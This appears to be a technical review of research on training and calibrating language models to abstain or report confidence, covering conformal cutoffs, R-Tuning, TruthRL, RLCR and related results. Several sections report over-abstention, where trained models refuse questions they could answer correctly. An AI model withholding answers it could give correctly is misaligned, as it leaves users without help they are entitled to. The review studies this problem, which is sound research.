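Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues (2024) applied conformal risk control to abstention in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*. Their method bounds the marginal error rate, which is the probability that the model both answers and is wrong. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* that the probability that an answer is correct, given that the model answered, is more useful because users can see whether the model answered.

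Xu and colleagues give two bounds. The first controls coverage by placing the cutoff at a chosen percentile of the calibration scores, which requires no labels. The second uses Bayes' rule to bound the accuracy of the answers, but it is calculated as if the model's accuracy on the calibration set were its exact true accuracy. With 200 questions and 60% accuracy, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the second bound is closer to an estimate than to a guarantee.

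Other methods from 2026 have reported the following results. The errors without abstention come from the same experiments.

| Method | Model and questions | Error without abstention | Target | Achieved error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 12.6% | 10% marginal | 9.4% | 95% |
| Gu and colleagues | Same | 12.6% | 5% marginal | 4.2% | 80% |
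| Dong and Shinnou | Llama-3.1-8B, trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.5% | 5% selective | 4.2% | 72% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) | about 16% | 20% selective | 7.8% | 78% |

Gu and colleagues sample 16 solutions to each problem and take a weighted vote, giving more weight to solutions that a separate scoring model rates highly. The winning answer's share of the vote is the confidence score. With 200 calibration problems, the extra 1 in the rule made only a modest difference. At a target of 5%, across five combinations of model and test, the chosen cutoffs gave average errors of 4.2% to 5.0% with it and 4.8% to 5.6% without it.

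Dong and Shinnou's score measures how much the meaning varies among ten sampled answers. Their theorem does not strictly cover the result in the table, because the published algorithm tests every cutoff at the full δ and continues after a failure. The average error still stayed below the target. They count a trivia answer as right if its sentence similarity to the reference reaches 0.6, and any mistakes in this grading carry over to the certified error rate. If 2% of the answers given are wrong but graded as right, the true error rate is at least 2%, even if the certified rate is 1%.

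Wang and colleagues use one batch of labelled questions to certify a safe starting cutoff and another to relax it by a limited amount. In the result shown in the table, the method withheld 22% of the answers, although answering nearly everything would have met the 20% error target. It was this cautious mainly because it started from the cutoff with the largest safety margin. Starting from the most permissive certified cutoff instead gave 99.97% coverage with 16.0% error. With the same model, the cautious version answered only 39% of trivia questions.

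All these methods accept or reject a whole answer. A biography may contain dozens of claims, most of them right, and rejecting it over one doubtful date withholds the correct claims too. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, apply a conformal cutoff to each claim in an answer and remove those that score below it.

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) proposes making doubtful claims vaguer instead of deleting them. If the model is unsure that Amelia Earhart was born on July 24, 1897, it might give only the year. The model generates increasingly general versions of each doubtful claim, scores them, and keeps the most specific one that passes the cutoff. Compared with deleting the claims, this reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve across five models by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on questions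 from 38 subjects. Coverage here measures the information retained, not the number of questions answered.

To choose a cutoff for a target risk, Goren and colleagues find the lowest cutoff that would make each calibration claim correct and take a percentile of these values. The measured risk was close to the target on average but varied between calibration sets. Some of this variation is expected because each set contained only about 55 biography prompts. Claims from one biography probably tend to be wrong together, so a thousand claims from these biographies would provide less information than a thousand independent questions.

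### What no choice of cutoff can fix

A model that is often wrong must abstain often to meet a strict target. Kotte gives the example of a 72-billion-parameter model that extracts names from news text with a base risk of 0.24, the average error when it never abstains. (Strictly, this is a graded loss, but the arithmetic is the same if 24 of 100 answers are wrong.) Suppose the target for selective risk is 0.10 and the score is perfect, so that every withheld answer is a wrong one. Withholding *x* answers leaves 24 − *x* errors among 100 − *x* answers, and this share falls to 10% only when *x* reaches 15.6. In general, the minimum abstention rate is

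(base risk − target)/(1 − target).

More calibration data or a better statistical bound cannot lower this floor. If the 10% target were for the marginal error rate instead, the floor would be 14%, because that rate divides the remaining errors by all 100 questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, five smaller models had an average base risk of 0.80, so they would have to abstain on at least 78% of questions to meet the same 10% target for selective risk.

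Real confidence scores are imperfect, so they require more abstention than the minimum. In the ten-question example, the base risk is 40%, and reaching a selective risk of 20% requires abstaining on at least 25% of questions. With the example's score, the most permissive cutoff that meets this target abstains on 40%.

Gu and colleagues show that a cutoff improves the accuracy of the released answers only if a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones passes it. In the ten-question example, a cutoff of 0.9 passes four of the six right answers but only one of the four wrong ones. If the score were uninformative, the two shares would be equal and accuracy would remain 60% at any coverage. Conformal risk control would still meet its target for the marginal error rate, but only by answering fewer questions, much like the coin toss described earlier.

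The guarantees also no longer hold when the questions change. Both Shen and Kotte found that cutoffs calibrated on one dataset usually missed their targets on another. The cutoff therefore needs to be recalibrated with labelled questions from the new setting, and again after any update to the model, since an update can change both the answers and the scores.

Even without any change, an average can hide a group of users who receive much worse answers. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, mixed trivia questions with the harder Natural Questions and aimed for a selective risk of 10%. Across streams with different mixtures, selective risk was about 5% to 7% on the trivia and 16% to 21% on Natural Questions. When trivia dominated, the overall figure met the target, but people asking the harder questions still faced the higher error rate.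 An operator can certify each group separately, but each group then needs its own labelled questions, with at least 299 answers per group for a target of 1%.

Online methods adjust the cutoff as questions arrive, which partly addresses changes in the kinds of questions asked. The method of Lee and colleagues learns from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after each answer and does not assume exchangeability. It keeps a probability for each of 1,000 possible cutoffs, uses these probabilities to draw one for each question, and lowers the probability of cutoffs that do badly. One rating provides information about many cutoffs, because every cutoff up to 0.8 would have released a wrong answer with a score of 0.8.

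The average excess over the target shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/√*T*, where *T* is the number of questions so far. With 1,000 cutoffs and 60,000 questions, the theorem still allows about five errors per hundred questions beyond the target. In one stream of that length, with four-fifths of the questions from Natural Questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a selective risk of 13.8% against the 10% target. In a simulated conversation of 15,000 questions, the method reduced errors from about 19% to 11%.

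Language models rated the answers in these experiments, and for the two question sets they could see the reference answer. Ordinary users often cannot tell whether an answer is right, because they don't already know it.

Abstentions also produce no feedback about whether the withheld answers were correct. Kotte proves that if a system learns only from the answers it releases, and questions can change arbitrarily, no method that ever answers can guarantee its target at every moment. A monitor that also received labels for the withheld answers avoided all violations in 16 transfers between datasets by abstaining whenever it could not certify the risk. Such a monitor needs continuous labelling, which an operator may be able to afford only for a sample of questions.

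### Certifying a trained-in cutoff

The binomial bound should also apply to a model with a trained-in cutoff, even if the model outputs no score. Dong and Shinnou state their result for a fixed cutoff on a score, but the proof uses only whether the system answered and whether it was wrong. The operator runs the model on labelled questions, counts its answers and errors, and calculates one bound. Because the operator does not search over cutoffs, the bound needs no correction for multiple tests.

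In the SimpleQA results described earlier, GPT-5-mini got about 900 of its 1,592 answers wrong. From these counts, one could state with 95% confidence that its selective risk on future questions from the same source is below about 59%. This bound is precise, but it doesn't help an operator who needs a risk of 10%. Without a confidence score for each answer, that operator needs a retrained version of the model, and choosing among several versions on the same calibration set again requires a correction for multiple tests.

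A cutoff stated in the prompt falls between a trained cutoff and an external one. Each number written in the prompt defines a separate policy. The operator can certify each policy in the same way, but has to run the model on the whole calibration set again each time. For an external cutoff, one set of scored and labelled drafts is enough to test every value.

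## Experiments that train a fixed policy of answering or abstaining

Researchers build training examples in which the model answers some questions and declines others. The rule they use to sort the questions determines the trained-in cutoff, often without anyone choosing a number.

### How labels imply a cutoff

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) introduced R-Tuning, a fine-tuning method that later researchers often use as a baseline. They had a pre-trained model answer each training question once, then put the questions it answered correctly in a "certain" set and the rest in an "uncertain" set. They fine-tuned models on examples that each contained a question, the correct answer, a prompt asking whether the model was sure, and "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on the set. In a variant, they replaced the answer to each uncertain question with a phrase such as "The answer is unknown",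 so that the model learned either to answer or to abstain.

This recipe sets no explicit cutoff, but the split implies one of about 0.5, which suits an error penalty of 1. Fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the frequencies in its training examples. If the model got 60% of some kind of question right, 60% of those examples end in "I am sure", so a model that always gives its most likely response will answer "I am sure" on every question of that kind. If it got 40% right, it will answer that it is unsure on every one.

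Other researchers choose the cutoff explicitly. Cheng and colleagues usually count a question as known only if all ten sampled answers are right. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) also sample ten answers, but they count a question as known if at least one is right.

The PGGB question got six right answers in ten, so it passes a label cutoff of 0.5 but fails one of 0.9, which requires nine. The model fine-tuned with the 0.5 cutoff should therefore answer the question, while the one fine-tuned with the 0.9 cutoff should say "I don't know".

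Ten samples are also a noisy measure. If a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, all ten samples are correct only 60% of the time, so the all-ten rule labels 40% of such questions unknown. The last column of the table gives the probability of a correct answer at which the two labels are equally likely. A model that learns the more frequent label would have its cutoff there.

| Rule for calling a question known | Label after 6 right answers in 10 | Implied cutoff |
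|---|---|---|
| Right on a single try | depends on the try | 0.50 |
| At least 1 of 10 right | known | 0.07 |
| At least 5 of 10 right | known | 0.45 |
| At least 9 of 10 right | unknown | 0.84 |
| All 10 right | unknown | 0.93 |

A rule can also set the share of questions to mark "unsure" instead of a probability cutoff. In another variant, Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each training question, ranked the questions by how much the answers disagreed, and marked the more uncertain half "unsure". If the questions are easy, that half may include many that the model nearly always gets right.

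The mix of training examples also affects how often the model abstains. Suppose 60% of questions of one kind are labelled known, and the developer includes every unknown question twice. Known questions then make up only 43% of the examples of that kind, so the model learns to abstain on all of them. Cheng and colleagues found that models refused more often as the share of "I don't know" examples rose. Yang and colleagues used equal numbers of questions that the model had answered correctly and incorrectly, to keep it from refusing too much or too little.

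### Over-abstention

These methods remove many errors but also many right answers. Zhang and colleagues tested the abstaining variant of R-Tuning on ParaRel, a set of factual questions about things such as a person's country of citizenship. Their largest model, LLaMA-13B, answered 44% of the questions and got 87% of those right. After ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answer to every question, the same model answered everything and got 66.5% right. Per hundred questions, the abstaining model gave 38 right and 6 wrong answers, compared with 67 right and 33 wrong for the other. The two models score about the same at an error penalty of 1, and the abstaining model scores better at any higher penalty.

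The same recipe did much worse with a smaller model on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. LLaMA-7B answered fewer than 10% of the questions and got only 46% of those right, so even at a penalty of 1 it scored below the always-abstain baseline.

Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on trivia with the all-ten rule. The model then answered 35% of the test questions, with a selective risk of 17%. It declined 43% of the questions labelled known, which it had previously answered correctly in all ten attempts. Further training on pairs of better and worse responses raised its correct answers from 29% to 39% of all questions, but lowered its justified refusals from 46% to 39%.

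Labels made for one model also work poorly for another. When Cheng and colleagues trained the same Llama model on labels from a Mistral model, the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 29% to 18%. With labels from a Baichuan model, it fell to 9%. A developer therefore has to sample and label again for each new model.

Cheng and colleagues also report that a stricter label cutoff makes the model more "truthful". They count every refusal of a question labelled unknown as truthful, so a model that refused everything would score 55% at the all-ten setting. A higher score therefore does not show that a stricter cutoff is better for users.

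With the lenient rule of Yang and colleagues, the model lost fewer correct answers. After training, LLaMA2-Chat-13B abstained on 10% of the trivia questions it had got right before. Among the questions it got wrong or declined both before and after training, it abstained on 48%. In a variant, each of the ten sampled answers became a separate training example, with "I don't know" replacing the wrong ones. The PGGB question would then appear six times with an answer and four times with a refusal, which moves the implied cutoff from 0.07 to roughly 0.5. Both abstention rates rose, as expected, to 16% and 68%.

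### Labels that go stale

The labels record what a model could answer before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning changes what it can answer. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) measures this change by fine-tuning LLaMA3-8B-Instruct only on the questions it already answered most reliably. The model's correctness rose on 69% of the MMLU questions where it had started below 0.5. An "I don't know" label on such a question can teach the model to decline a question it has just become able to answer. The paper identifies this as a significant cause of over-refusal. Not all of those labels were out of date, however, because correctness can rise without reaching the cutoff.

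The ParaRel results fit this explanation. LLaMA-13B got 41.5% of the test questions right before fine-tuning and 66.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. The abstaining variant answered 44% of them, which is much closer to the model's accuracy before fine-tuning than after it.

### A reward in place of labels

Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels because it scores the model's current responses. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this error penalty of 1 fixes the cutoff at 0.5.

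Wei and colleagues used a three-valued reward to train Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and supplied retrieved documents with each question. Before training, the model got 48.8% right and 43.5% wrong. Afterwards it got 56.6% right and 19.4% wrong, so its selective risk (the share of its answers that were wrong) fell from 47% to 26%. When trained with a simpler reward that gave −1 for both errors and abstentions, the model almost never abstained and got 60.3% right and 39.5% wrong. Per hundred questions, the three-valued reward produced about 4 fewer right answers and 20 fewer wrong ones than the simpler reward.

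They also trained versions with other rewards for abstaining. If abstaining earns *r*, answering is better when *p* exceeds (1 + *r*)/2. The table shows their results per hundred questions and the scores calculated from them at three error penalties.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied cutoff | Right | Wrong | Score at *L* = 1 | Score at *L* = 3 | Score at *L* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 30.8 | −23.0 | −184.4 |
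| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 37.2 | −1.6 | −118.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 34.7 | 3.1 | −91.7 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of zero gives the best balance, but their measure subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which assumes a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. At a penalty of 3, only the version with a reward of 0.5 does better than never answering. An operator who needs a cutoff of 0.9 should not use any of these versions without a further check on its answers.

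These three versions moved in the expected direction, but finer changes to the reward may not have the expected effect. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports training TruthRL models with abstention rewards of −1, −0.9, −0.75, −0.5 and 0. These imply cutoffs of 0, 0.05, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, so coverage should fall gradually, but it was nearly full at −1, dropped sharply at −0.9, and then showed little consistent change. A likely cause is the division by the standard deviation described earlier, which can make a small advantage for abstaining count as much as a large one.

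The three-valued reward can also drive a model to abstain on everything early in training, according to *KARL* (2026). Che and colleagues analysed this kind of collapse. KARL therefore starts with a right-or-wrong reward and trains abstention in a second stage. *TIAR* instead adjusts the reward for abstaining to the model's success rate on each question, *p*. The reward is the expected loss avoided minus the expected gain given up, or 1 − 2*p*. Abstaining is still the better choice only when *p* is below 0.5, so this strengthens the incentive without moving the cutoff.

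Grading mistakes also shift the cutoff. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got almost none right. They attribute this to the checker failing to recognise partly correct answers. If a grader rejects half of all right answers, an answer that is certain to be right has only a 50% chance of earning +1, and the intended cutoff of 0.5 rises to 1.

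### Training on questions with missing information

Some successors to TruthRL teach a different kind of abstention, for questions that nobody could answer from the information given. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a mixture of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the model earns 1 for a right answer to an answerable question, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". On an unanswerable question, it earns 0.3 for "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it also identifies what is missing.

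When a question is clearly answerable, this reward makes any guess better than abstaining, however unlikely the guess is to be right. The cutoff applies to the probability that the question has an answer. For a model that is right on 60% of answerable questions and always identifies what is missing from unanswerable ones, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the question has more than a 38% chance of being answerable. Liang and colleagues report that their small model handled unanswerable questions about as well as much larger ones, including DeepSeek-R1. That result is weak evidence of how the model would treat a hard question with a definite answer, such as PGGB.

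Such training can need very little data. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, used one problem about the cost of a payphone call, with the initial rate left out. They instructed a frozen copy of the model to abstain if a question is unanswerable, then trained the original, without that instruction, to match the copy's next-token probabilities. Training took ten updates, each using 32 attempts at the problem.

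On a test that mixed answerable and unanswerable questions, training raised the share of unanswerable ones that Qwen3-4B handled correctly from 47.0% to 86.1%. Putting the instruction in the prompt, without training, achieved 74.8%. Training also raised mistaken abstentions on answerable questions from 0 to 3.2%, and the larger Qwen3-8B showed a similar pattern. The results depended on the training problem. Of six other problems that Li and Gu tried with Qwen3-4B, two had almost no effect and two produced mistaken abstentions on more than 6% of answerable questions. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, reached its best accuracy after four updates and had fallen below the prompted version by the tenth. The choice of problem and the number of updates determine how cautious the model becomes, since this method has no cutoff to set.

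### A boundary that moves with the questions

A model trained to abstain on one kind of question may behave very differently on another. One variant trained by Yang and colleagues abstained on 68% of the trivia questions it could not answer, but on only 10% of such questions in MMLU, where it could pick one of the listed options. When the researchers added 284 MMLU questions to the 8,000 trivia questions in the training set, the abstention rate on MMLU questions the model could not answer rose to 79%, but the rate on questions it had previously got right also rose, from 4% to 45%.

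Wei and colleagues found the opposite problem with their own version of R-Tuning. This version labelled a question unknown only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong, which implies a cutoff close to zero and therefore few abstentions. But after training on CRAG, the model abstained on 91% of school mathematics problems, which were unlike its training questions, even though the original model had solved 83% of them.

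TruthRL transferred better to the same mathematics problems, where the model abstained on under 3% and got 85% right. But on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, it got 15.0% right and 15.9% wrong even with retrieved documents. Its selective risk there was 51%, which is twice that on CRAG and slightly more than a correctly applied cutoff of 0.5 would allow.

According to Liang and colleagues, paraphrasing a question can also change whether a model fine-tuned to refuse does so, and the refusals it learns often follow a template.

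### The case for a fixed policy, and its limits

Despite these problems, a trained-in policy has practical advantages. The model needs only one response to each question, because sampling takes place during training, and the operator needs no confidence score, separate scorer or token probabilities. The behaviour is also stored in the weights, so people who download the model or use it through a careless operator still get the abstentions, whereas an instruction in the prompt works only as long as the operator keeps it there. A model trained to explain what is missing also helps the user more than software that replaces a low-scoring answer with "I don't know".

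Training may also improve the confidence signal. Zhang and colleagues compared a model fine-tuned on uncertainty labels with an ordinarily fine-tuned model whose confidence came from agreement among ten samples. With LLaMA-13B on ParaRel, average precision, which rewards ranking right answers above wrong ones, was 95.4% for the model trained on uncertainty labels and 89.4% for the other. The 95.4% figure is based on the probability of the words "I am sure", so it shows the value of a trained score rather than a fixed decision to answer or abstain. Zhang and colleagues list the binary confidence their model expresses as a limitation.

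Wei and colleagues argue that abstention is necessary because even a perfectly calibrated model will make things up when it lacks knowledge if it always answers. This is a good reason not to show users every answer, but it is not a reason to prefer training to an external cutoff, which would also withhold the made-up answers.

Most of these experiments cannot settle the choice between a trained cutoff and one set at the time of use, because they test each trained model at only one operating point. A single point is sometimes enough to rank two models. On CRAG without retrieved documents, Qwen2.5-7B trained with TruthRL gave more right answers than the R-Tuning version (24.9% against 14.5%) and fewer wrong ones (8.7% against 21.9%), so it is better at any error penalty. On Natural Questions, the R-Tuning version got 11.7% right and 12.6% wrong, while the TruthRL version got 23.5% right and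 25.0% wrong. Wei and colleagues' measure puts R-Tuning slightly ahead, at −0.9 against −1.6, but both versions have a selective risk of about 52%, and the TruthRL version answers twice as many questions. It might make far fewer errors if it gave only the more reliable half of its answers, but a test at one operating point cannot show whether it would.

A system may have a lower error rate at a single point only because it answers fewer questions, so researchers have to compare systems at the same coverage or trace a whole risk-coverage curve. Tracing the curve requires either several trained policies, as in Mohamadi and colleagues' Reinforced Hesitation, which varies the penalty between training runs, or one model trained to follow different cutoffs.

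The experiments also cover a narrow range of questions. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) lists six reinforcement-learning methods for abstention, including TruthRL and Abstain-R1, and notes that all of them use tasks with a verifiable answer, a missing premise or a similarly checkable signal. Many questions in medicine and law instead ask whether the evidence is strong enough to support a conclusion, and developers have no answer key for computing the reward when training abstention on those questions.

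## Experiments that train models to report confidence

A developer can train a model to attach a probability to every answer and let the operator or user set the cutoff, instead of teaching the model when to abstain. In experiments, this training often improves either the calibration of those probabilities or their ranking much more than the other.

### From classifiers to stated percentages

Kadavath and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate P(IK), the probability that a model can answer a question. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, they put 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" into the training set, so that the classifier would learn a probability of about two-thirds. With their largest model (52 billion parameters), the classifier was well calibrated on new trivia questions and had an AUROC of 0.864.

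The trivia classifier carried over to other tasks unevenly. On arithmetic, its AUROC was even higher, at 0.928, but its Brier score was 0.194, worse than the 0.042 of a classifier whose training included arithmetic. On a story-completion test, it gave nearly every question a low score. P(IK) responded sensibly to new information. For a question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers supplied a relevant Wikipedia article.

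Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to write its confidence as a number or a word, using about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions. They labelled each answer with GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question. They then tested the model on questions with several correct answers, such as naming any prime below 208. GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the training types and 65% on these, so its confidence needed to rise, but it rose only part of the way. Its Brier score was 0.22, better than the 0.34 from giving one fixed probability for every question. On multiplication and division, the trained model did no better than the fixed probability. Lin and colleagues considered reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule more principled, but chose supervised training partly because it was easier through OpenAI's interface.

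Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, found that prompting alone gave poor confidence scores for open models. Calibration did not improve as the models became more accurate, although some researchers had hoped that better models would make confidence training unnecessary. They fine-tuned models of 7 and 13 billion parameters to predict whether a given answer was right, and a thousand graded answers were enough to beat the untrained methods. Adding a term that kept the model's predictions close to the original ones cut the calibration error from 29.9% to 10.8%, while the AUROC barely changed (0.702 to 0.716). Capable models also learned to judge answers written by a different model, so an operator can use one model to answer and another to score the answers.

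### A reward for calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), includes the scoring rule in the reward. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty, and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Its reward is the one derived earlier, correctness − (*q* − correctness)², where correctness is 1 or 0. At a confidence of 0.9, the reward is 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. At 0.5, the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25. For the PGGB answer, which is right 60% of the time, the average reward is 0.36 if the model reports 0.6 and 0.27 if it reports 0.9.

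The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. To vary the uncertainty, they removed one of the relevant paragraphs from a third of the examples, both from another third and neither from the rest. The table compares RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correctness. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping the answers by confidence.

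| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | AUROC, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Stated, after ordinary training | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Separate classifier, after ordinary training | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Token probability, after ordinary training | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
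| Stated, after RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

After ordinary training, the stated confidence was useless for choosing among answers. RLCR made it informative and lowered accuracy by about one point. Ranking improved less than the fall in calibration error suggests. The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking, as Terven and colleagues point out. A model that reported 0.62 on every HotpotQA question would be perfectly calibrated on average and have a Brier score of 0.235, and RLCR reached 0.21. Token probabilities ranked the HotpotQA answers slightly better than RLCR did, so an operator with access to those probabilities and a calibration set might not need RLCR on familiar questions. RLCR's advantage was clearer on the six other tests, although the average gap between confidence and accuracy there was still large, at 21 percentage points.

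In a second experiment, with 15,000 mathematics problems, RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 at the same accuracy of about 73%. A separate classifier was equally well calibrated and better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR also reached an AUROC of 0.78 after a short round of fine-tuning on 500 written analyses of uncertainty, but its accuracy on other kinds of questions fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

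The written analysis improves calibration less than the reward does. When Damani and colleagues told the HotpotQA model to skip the analysis, its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113 and its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the ordinarily trained model to write the same kind of analysis reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Training for every cutoff at once

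Wu and colleagues also wanted one model to serve users with different cutoffs, and they compared several ways to do this. Their goal, which they call behavioural calibration, is that the model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds whatever cutoff *t* the user specifies. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, on about 17,000 mathematics problems.

**A sampled cutoff in the prompt.** For each training problem, Wu and colleagues drew *t* at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt, and applied the matching error penalty. The model did not learn to use the cutoff, and its refusals were about the same whatever value the prompt stated. It refused too much even at *t* = 0, where abstaining can never score better than answering. They attributed this to noise from training on so many cutoffs at once.

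He and colleagues reproduced the failure and traced it mainly to the division by the standard deviation described earlier, because most groups of sampled responses contained only one or two distinct rewards. When they removed the division and used smaller rewards and penalties at high cutoffs, the model's average abstention rate over eight tests rose from about 19% at a stated cutoff of 0.1 to 49% at 0.9. When they restored the division, the model again ignored the cutoff. The original failure is therefore weak evidence about what a small model can learn.

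In the **stated confidence** method, the model writes a confidence after its answer, and software abstains if the number is below *t*. One version uses the same reward as RLCR. Another uses a logarithmic reward, and Wu and colleagues clipped the confidence to keep its penalties finite.

**The critic's estimate.** Some reinforcement learning algorithms train a second network, the critic, to predict the reward that a response will earn. If the reward depends only on correctness, this prediction estimates the probability that the response is correct. Wu and colleagues use the critic's prediction at the end of each response as the confidence score. This requires no extra text, but the developer has to keep running the critic after training.

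The main test was BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Signal-to-noise gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29.1% | 0.715 | 0.632 | 0.084 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 36.1% | 0.786 | 0.560 | 0.101 |
| Stated confidence, Brier reward | 39.5% | 0.902 | 0.177 | 0.802 |
| Stated confidence, logarithmic reward | 36.4% | 0.854 | 0.174 | 1.097 |
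| Critic's estimate | 38.7% | 0.881 | 0.061 | 1.202 |
| GPT-5, prompted for its confidence | 68.0% | 0.706 | 0.160 | 0.207 |

Training with the Brier reward raised the AUROC from 0.786 to 0.902 compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, with no loss of accuracy. The small model's confidence also separated its right answers from its wrong ones much better than GPT-5's did, but GPT-5 had no special training for this task and solved far more of the problems. The test had only 100 problems, so the smaller differences among the trained versions may be due to chance.

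The last column needs some care. The signal-to-noise ratio is the number of right answers given divided by the number of wrong ones. Wu and colleagues average both counts over all cutoffs from 0 to 1, divide the resulting ratio by the ratio when the model answers everything, and take the logarithm. An answer with confidence *c* gets through at a share *c* of the cutoffs, so the gain is simply the logarithm of

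(average confidence in right answers) / (average confidence in wrong answers).

In the ten-question example these averages are 0.82 and 0.615, which gives a gain of 0.29. A gain of 0.802 means average confidence was 2.2 times as high on right answers as on wrong ones, compared with 1.1 times after ordinary training.

The gain does not measure calibration, because halving every score leaves it unchanged. It also depends on more than ranking. Squaring the ten scores raises the gain from 0.29 to 0.47 but keeps the answers in the same order, so every point on the risk-coverage curve stays the same. This may be why the logarithmic version had a higher gain than the Brier version but a lower AUROC.

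### Confidence in single steps

A long solution can contain one bad step among many good ones, so Wu and colleagues also trained the model to attach a confidence to each step. Because nobody had labelled the steps as right or wrong, the researchers combined the step confidences into a single number and rewarded it according to whether the final answer was right.

How the step confidences are combined affects what the model learns. If the solution's confidence is their product, ten steps at 80% give 11%. That may be accurate for a wrong solution, even though every step looks fairly safe. If the solution's confidence is their minimum, the model can reach 11% only by giving at least one step 11%, which pushes it to identify the weakest step.

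As a test, GPT-5 judged whether each step was right, given the correct final answer. The AUROC for steps was 0.617 before training, 0.741 after training with the product and 0.788 after training with the minimum. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.719. Gemini had a lower calibration error than the version trained with the minimum (0.130 against 0.258). This was mainly because 89% of Gemini's steps were right, against 54% for the trained version, and a model that is nearly always right looks well calibrated if it is nearly certain of everything.

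The critic was not useful for judging single steps, because it estimates the chance that the whole solution will succeed. Its estimate fell when the model identified a contradiction, not at the earlier mistake that caused it. Software that used this estimate to highlight mistakes would mark the wrong sentence.

### Why better ranking does not make 0.9 mean 90% right

Wu and colleagues also gave the mathematics-trained model factual questions from SimpleQA. The table shows how the version trained with the Brier reward performed on four tests. The AIME problems come from a competition for school students and are easier than those in BeyondAIME.

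| Test | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 75.5% | 0.955 | 0.032 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.1% | 0.951 | 0.077 |
| BeyondAIME | 39.5% | 0.902 | 0.177 |
| SimpleQA | 5.8% | 0.704 | 0.459 |

Some of the skill transferred from judging mathematical answers to judging factual ones. AUROC on SimpleQA rose from 0.561 before training, and Wu and colleagues describe calibration as a transferable "meta-skill". But the calibration error rises steadily as the questions get harder. With 5.8% of answers right and an average gap of about 46 points, the model must have reported roughly 50% confidence on a typical question.

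Wu and colleagues also report that at a cutoff of 0.5, the system made the right decision on 54.0% of the SimpleQA questions, either giving a right answer or withholding a wrong one. It had right answers to only 5.8% of the questions, so nearly all its bad decisions were to release wrong answers. At least 89% of the answers it released must have been wrong.

This is because AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones and ignores how many there are of each. Suppose a model's confidence ranks answers equally well on every test, and is above 0.9 for 60% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. If the model gets 75.5% of the questions right overall, as on AIME 2024, then 95% of its answers with confidence above 0.9 are right. With the accuracy on BeyondAIME the figure is 80%, and with the accuracy on SimpleQA it is 27%.

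Recalibration can correct a model's confidence numbers, but it can't make more of its answers right. Given the model's accuracy on SimpleQA, nine in ten released answers would be right only if a right answer were about 146 times as likely as a wrong one to pass the cutoff. With an AUROC of 0.704, a cutoff that selective would probably release almost nothing. Using a larger model doesn't solve the problem either. When He and colleagues applied RLCR to a model with 30 billion parameters, it scored −0.31 on a checked version of SimpleQA, averaged over cutoffs from 0 to 0.9. That is no better than after ordinary training, and a system that never answered would have scored 0.

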